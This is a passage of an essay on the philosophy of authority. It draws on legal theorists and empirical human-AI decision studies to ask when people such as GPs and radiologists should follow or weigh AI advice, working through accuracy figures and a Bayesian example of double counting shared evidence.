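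His alternative is a habit of obeying. A habit in his sense is automatic, can be trained, and gives way when something unusual happens. He borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, of a cowboy who rides beside a herd on a familiar path and steers it only if something spooks the cattle. Similarly, most people drive to work without thinking about the route until they hear of roadworks. Once something interrupts the habit, the person considers every reason.

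An employee who sometimes finishes early decides not to think about whether to leave early, because weighing it up every day isn't worth the trouble. Over lunch, she uses today as an example while discussing this policy and realises that today would be an excellent day to leave early. If her policy excludes reasons in Raz's sense, she may think this but not act on it, so she has to stay. Quigley calls this result bizarre, because the employee has already done the thinking that the policy was meant to spare her.

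Raz's normal justification thesis compares following an authority only with working things out for oneself. Quigley argues that a defeasible habit of obeying does better than either, and that on Raz's own terms people therefore have no exclusionary reasons to obey. If he is right, Raz can't use exclusionary reasons to distinguish a directive from good evidence about what to do.

The habit is close to one of Regan's indicator-rules, but it is easier to reopen the question, since any sufficiently surprising circumstance is enough. Quigley adds that people have some reason to comply even with a poor directive, because every exception weakens a useful habit. Regan could accept this reason, since it comes from the effects of disobeying and not from the directive.

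Following a system by habit, except when something seems suspicious, can do better or worse than always following it, depending on how well people's suspicions pick out its mistakes. Suppose the system is right about 90 moles in 100. The GP follows it on all but 10 that make her suspicious, and she decides those herself and gets 7 right. If the system would have been right on only 5 of those 10, she gets 92 of the 100 right. If her suspicions are unrelated to its mistakes, it would have been right on 9 of the 10, and she gets 88 right.

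Quigley replies that someone who stops to think and finds that she doesn't know enough can still defer. That is a good reply for people who notice how little they know. He also says that if people's bias is too strong to correct for, they can't judge where they are experts either, so Raz's account has the same problem. But whatever the right theory of authority is, the GP who goes from 90 to 88 would have done better not to stop and think.

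### Rules for people who may know better

A health service that employs many GPs has to set one policy for all of them. Suppose half of them choose their overrides well and are right about 93 moles in 100. The other half act on weak hunches, correcting 1 mistake and overturning 5 right answers, and are right about 86. The GPs will average 89.5 if the service allows overrides and 90 if it forbids them. Unless the service can tell the two groups apart, it has reason to forbid overrides, although half of its GPs have reason to make them.

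Larry Alexander, the legal theorist whose worry about fallible subjects Hurd reported, calls this situation "the gap" in *The Gap* (1991). According to Alexander, a gap is always possible between what people have reason to do and what they have reason to make their rules require. An exception that would be right in one case may do more harm than good overall, because people will apply it wrongly more often than rightly. The people who write a rule may also know more, or have better conditions for thinking, than those who apply it on the spot.

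This argument doesn't require a directive to be a reason for action. Alexander denies that laws are first-order reasons. Even in a democracy, he thinks the will of the majority would have a better claim to be one than the law, and he doubts that too. So an institution can have good grounds for demanding obedience even if its directives are only evidence. Regan's view doesn't imply that courts, hospitals and armies should present their orders as suggestions.

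An uncomfortable consequence is that the health service may have to discipline a GP for a correct override that she had every reason to make. Alexander accepts that it can be morally good to punish people for breaking good rules for good reasons, but he says that people find this hard to do. An official who knows that the GP was right will be tempted to let her off, and other GPs will then expect the same leniency.

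He considers several ways to close the gap. One is to write the exception into the rule, so that GPs must follow the system unless the reasons against doing so are stronger, even after counting the damage that exceptions do to the rule. But then each GP applies her own judgment to every case, which the rule was meant to prevent. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer proposed a presumption instead, under which people may break a rule only if the reasons for breaking it outweigh the reasons for keeping it by some fixed margin. Alexander replies that the gap remains in cases where the reasons for breaking the rule are stronger by less than that margin. If the service let GPs override the system only when they were at least 75 per cent sure that it was wrong, a GP who was rightly 60 per cent sure would still have better reason to break the rule than to keep it.

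Emily Sherwin adds that rules will not work if officials offer them merely as guides, because people misjudge when a rule is wrong. Sherwin (2016), in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, then asks whether it can be rational to keep following a rule when it gives the wrong answer. The most promising defence she finds uses Michael Bratman's theory of planning. On this theory, someone can rationally act on an earlier intention without reconsidering it, if being disposed to do so serves her well over time. A GP who sensibly resolved to follow the system could then rationally follow it even when it is wrong.

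Sherwin thinks that this defence overlooks belief, because it works only while the GP has no opinion about the case in front of her. Once she concludes that she ought not to follow the system this time, Bratman's theory no longer supports her in following it. She could protect her resolution by not looking at the evidence, but then she would be like the shipowner in a story by the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford, who suppressed his doubts about a ship and sent it to sea, where it sank. Sherwin grants that nobody can think through all the evidence that comes her way, but still concludes that the gap remains. Hurd (2018) similarly concluded that theories like Bratman's succeed only by endorsing irrational belief.

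Their difficulty is smaller for accurate advice than for blunt rules. A driver on an empty road may know that the speed limit there is too low. But when the GP disagrees with the system, she should usually conclude from its record that it is probably right, as it is in 27 of the 34 disagreements. Following it then fits what she has most reason to believe. A conflict arises only if she still thinks the system is wrong after allowing for its record. Regan would then have her override it, and Alexander would say that the service may have reason to forbid her to.

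### People who receive AI advice

How often people are in that last position, and how often they only think they are, is a factual question. Experimenters study it by giving people questions with known answers, with and without an AI system's answer, and comparing their scores with the system's own. They can then tell whether weighing the advice or following it is more accurate, for which people and on which tasks.

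Comparisons of accuracy can't show whether an output gives anyone a reason to act. If everyone did best by always following the system, Raz could say, at least on his original account, that it satisfied his normal justification thesis and so had authority. Regan could say that people should adopt the indicator-rule of following it. On Hurd's view, the outputs would be excellent reasons for belief and nothing else. All three would tell people to do the same thing, so no accuracy score could support one view over the others.

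Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences by Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI help did better than people without it by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Where the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Where people were better alone, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46.

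In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements in their data, a person made the final decision after receiving the system's input, so these figures bear directly on weighing. They need some caution because the results varied a great deal between experiments and the systems are now years old. The comparison is also a little unfair to the combination, since it picks the better performer afterwards, while a real user has to decide beforehand whom to trust.

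In a pair of experiments, participants judged either whether hotel reviews were fake or what birds photographs showed, with predictions from a system that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. On hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the system, which was worse than the system alone. On birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the system, which was better than either alone.

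If the people's mistakes were independent of the system's, and people kept the answers on which they and the system agreed, they would have disagreed with it on about 48 reviews in 100. They settled about 29 of those correctly, fewer than the roughly 33 the system got right. They would have disagreed with it on about 36 birds in 100 and settled about 31 correctly, more than the roughly 14 the system got right or the 22 they had first got right themselves. So they could tell when to follow the system on birds but not on reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging whom to trust on it. This is a problem for advice in general, since people mostly seek it on matters where they are weak.

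*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including dermatologists looking at skin lesions and members of the public trying to spot deepfake videos. The AI systems were right 77 per cent of the time. In about 21 per cent of cases, the person's first answer was wrong and the system's was right. People switched to the right answer in 34 per cent of these cases. In about 13 per cent of cases, the person was right and the system was wrong, and people kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time.

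On these averages, people settled 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements correctly. They would have settled 21 correctly by always following the system and 13 by always ignoring it. They overrode it 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong but also 66 per cent when it was right. They were only 1.2 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice, and overriding does better than always following the system only if that ratio is above 1.6 (21 ÷ 13). In some of the datasets behind these averages, people with advice did better than the system alone.

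Berger and colleagues use a formula that shows what such behaviour would do to the GP. Let *h* be her accuracy and *s* the system's. Let *H* be the share of right advice that she adopts when she first disagrees with it, and *F* the share of wrong advice. Then her accuracy with advice is

*hs* + *h*(1 − *s*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *h*)*sH*.

The first term covers the moles that both get right, the second covers the wrong advice that she resists, and the third covers the right advice that she accepts. With *h* = 0.7, *s* = 0.9, *H* = 0.34 and *F* = 0.2, she is right about 78 moles in 100, slightly fewer than if she had settled every disagreement by tossing a coin.

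People may do worse by weighing better advice than by following it, even when they are told how reliable it is. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect deception with the help of a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, and they had information about its accuracy and its confidence. They were right 76 per cent of the time, but could have been right about 89 per cent of the time by always agreeing with the model.

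People can also follow advice too much. The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Their accuracy was about 80 per cent normally but between 20 and 45 per cent when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect without removing it. If the radiologists had kept their own right answers as often as the people in Berger's datasets did, they would have been right about 64 per cent of the time when the suggestions were wrong. The review also cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI system read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

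The mammogram result covers only the cases in which the advice was wrong, so it doesn't show that weighing advice does better than following it. Someone who always followed the advice would have got all of those cases wrong and all the others right. In both sets of results, people's decisions to accept or reject advice had too little to do with whether it was right.

### Radiologists who counted the same X-ray twice

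An experiment with 227 professional radiologists helps explain why. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had them judge how likely patients were to have certain conditions visible on a chest X-ray. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and sometimes also saw a model's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The model used only the X-ray, and the researchers told the radiologists so. Because most of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined judgment of five specialists.

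Accuracy was the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The model scored 0.85, better than 78 per cent of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the model's probabilities with the radiologists' own scored 0.88, so the radiologists' probabilities added useful information.

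When radiologists saw the model's probabilities, their own estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The model's probabilities made them more accurate when the model was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. The probabilities also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who were confidently ruling a condition out less accurate. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, made their judgments somewhat more accurate. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

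Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight compared with their own information, and they treated the predictions as independent of what they had seen for themselves, although both came from the same X-ray. On the researchers' analysis, underweighting alone could not have made anyone worse off, because it still moves a person in the right direction. Treating the two as independent can make a person worse off.

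Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have fluid in the lungs, and that a faint shadow on an X-ray raises the probability to 40 per cent. In odds, the shadow takes a radiologist from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of six. The model detects the same shadow and also displays 40 per cent. Given its output, her own finding adds almost nothing, if anything, so she should stay at 40. If she treats the output as new evidence, she multiplies by six again and reaches 4:1, or 80 per cent. If she gives the output half weight, which the researchers model as multiplying by the square root of six, she reaches 62 per cent. That would be too low if the model had independent evidence, but here it is too high, and she may now treat a healthy patient.

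Raz and Regan warned about this double counting, and here it happened among professionals working with real X-rays. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in theory, that advice can make decisions worse when people ignore the overlap between their own information and the system's.

The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, a hospital should give most cases either to the model alone or to a radiologist who can't see its output, and few to a radiologist who can. They also found that if radiologists combined the model's output with their own judgment correctly, far more cases should go to radiologists with the model's help. So the experiment doesn't favour following over weighing in general. It shows that the success of weighing depends heavily on a skill these radiologists lacked, at least with a model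 from 2019 and after a short training session with 50 examples.

### Letting someone else break the tie

If the trouble lies in how people combine an output with their own view, someone else could do the combining. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI system answer separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person, who hasn't seen the system's answer either, decides. Nobody worked this way in the study, which used recorded answers to calculate how pairs of people would have done.

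The arrangement beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person agreed with the system 71 per cent of the time when it was right, about twice as often as people who received its advice directly, but rejected it only 47 per cent of the time when it was wrong. On those averages, the arrangement settles about 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly, the same as always following the system would have. Its advantages are that people make the final decisions and keep practising, but it requires a second person for 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

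Explanations from the AI system did not consistently make people better at telling right advice from wrong. Across 16 comparisons in which people saw an explanation along with the advice, the arrangement with a second person still did better in 11 and worse in 3. All three worse results came from the fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, so a second person was barely more accurate than chance.

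For someone with the evidential view, this is an attractive way to use an output, because it counts as one vote out of three and nobody has to judge in the moment how much it is worth. But the arrangement can do worse than the system alone. With two GPs who are each right about 70 moles in 100 and a system that is right about 90, it would get about 87 right.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, offers a stronger case for weighing. People gave a first answer and could then switch to either of two AI answers. Alone, they were right slightly more than a third of the time. A randomly chosen AI was right a little over half the time, and a benchmark that picked the best AI on the team for each question was right about three quarters of the time. With AI help, people were right 81.7 per cent of the time, which is better than they would have done by following the benchmark's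 choice on every question.

They rarely did this by giving answers of their own, since only 7.7 per cent of the final answers differed from both AI answers. They mostly chose between the two, and a person may recognise a right answer that she could not have produced.

The GP could similarly use two systems that are each right about 90 moles in 100 and err independently, and go by her own opinion whenever they disagree, like the doctor whose two dosing systems displayed different doses. Both systems would be right about 81 moles and wrong about 1, and she would judge between 12 and 13 of the other 18 correctly. She would get nearly 94 right in total, compared with about 90 if she followed either system alone, and she would never have to decide when to overrule them both. The gain shrinks if the systems tend to make the same mistakes, as they may if their developers trained them on the same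 photographs.
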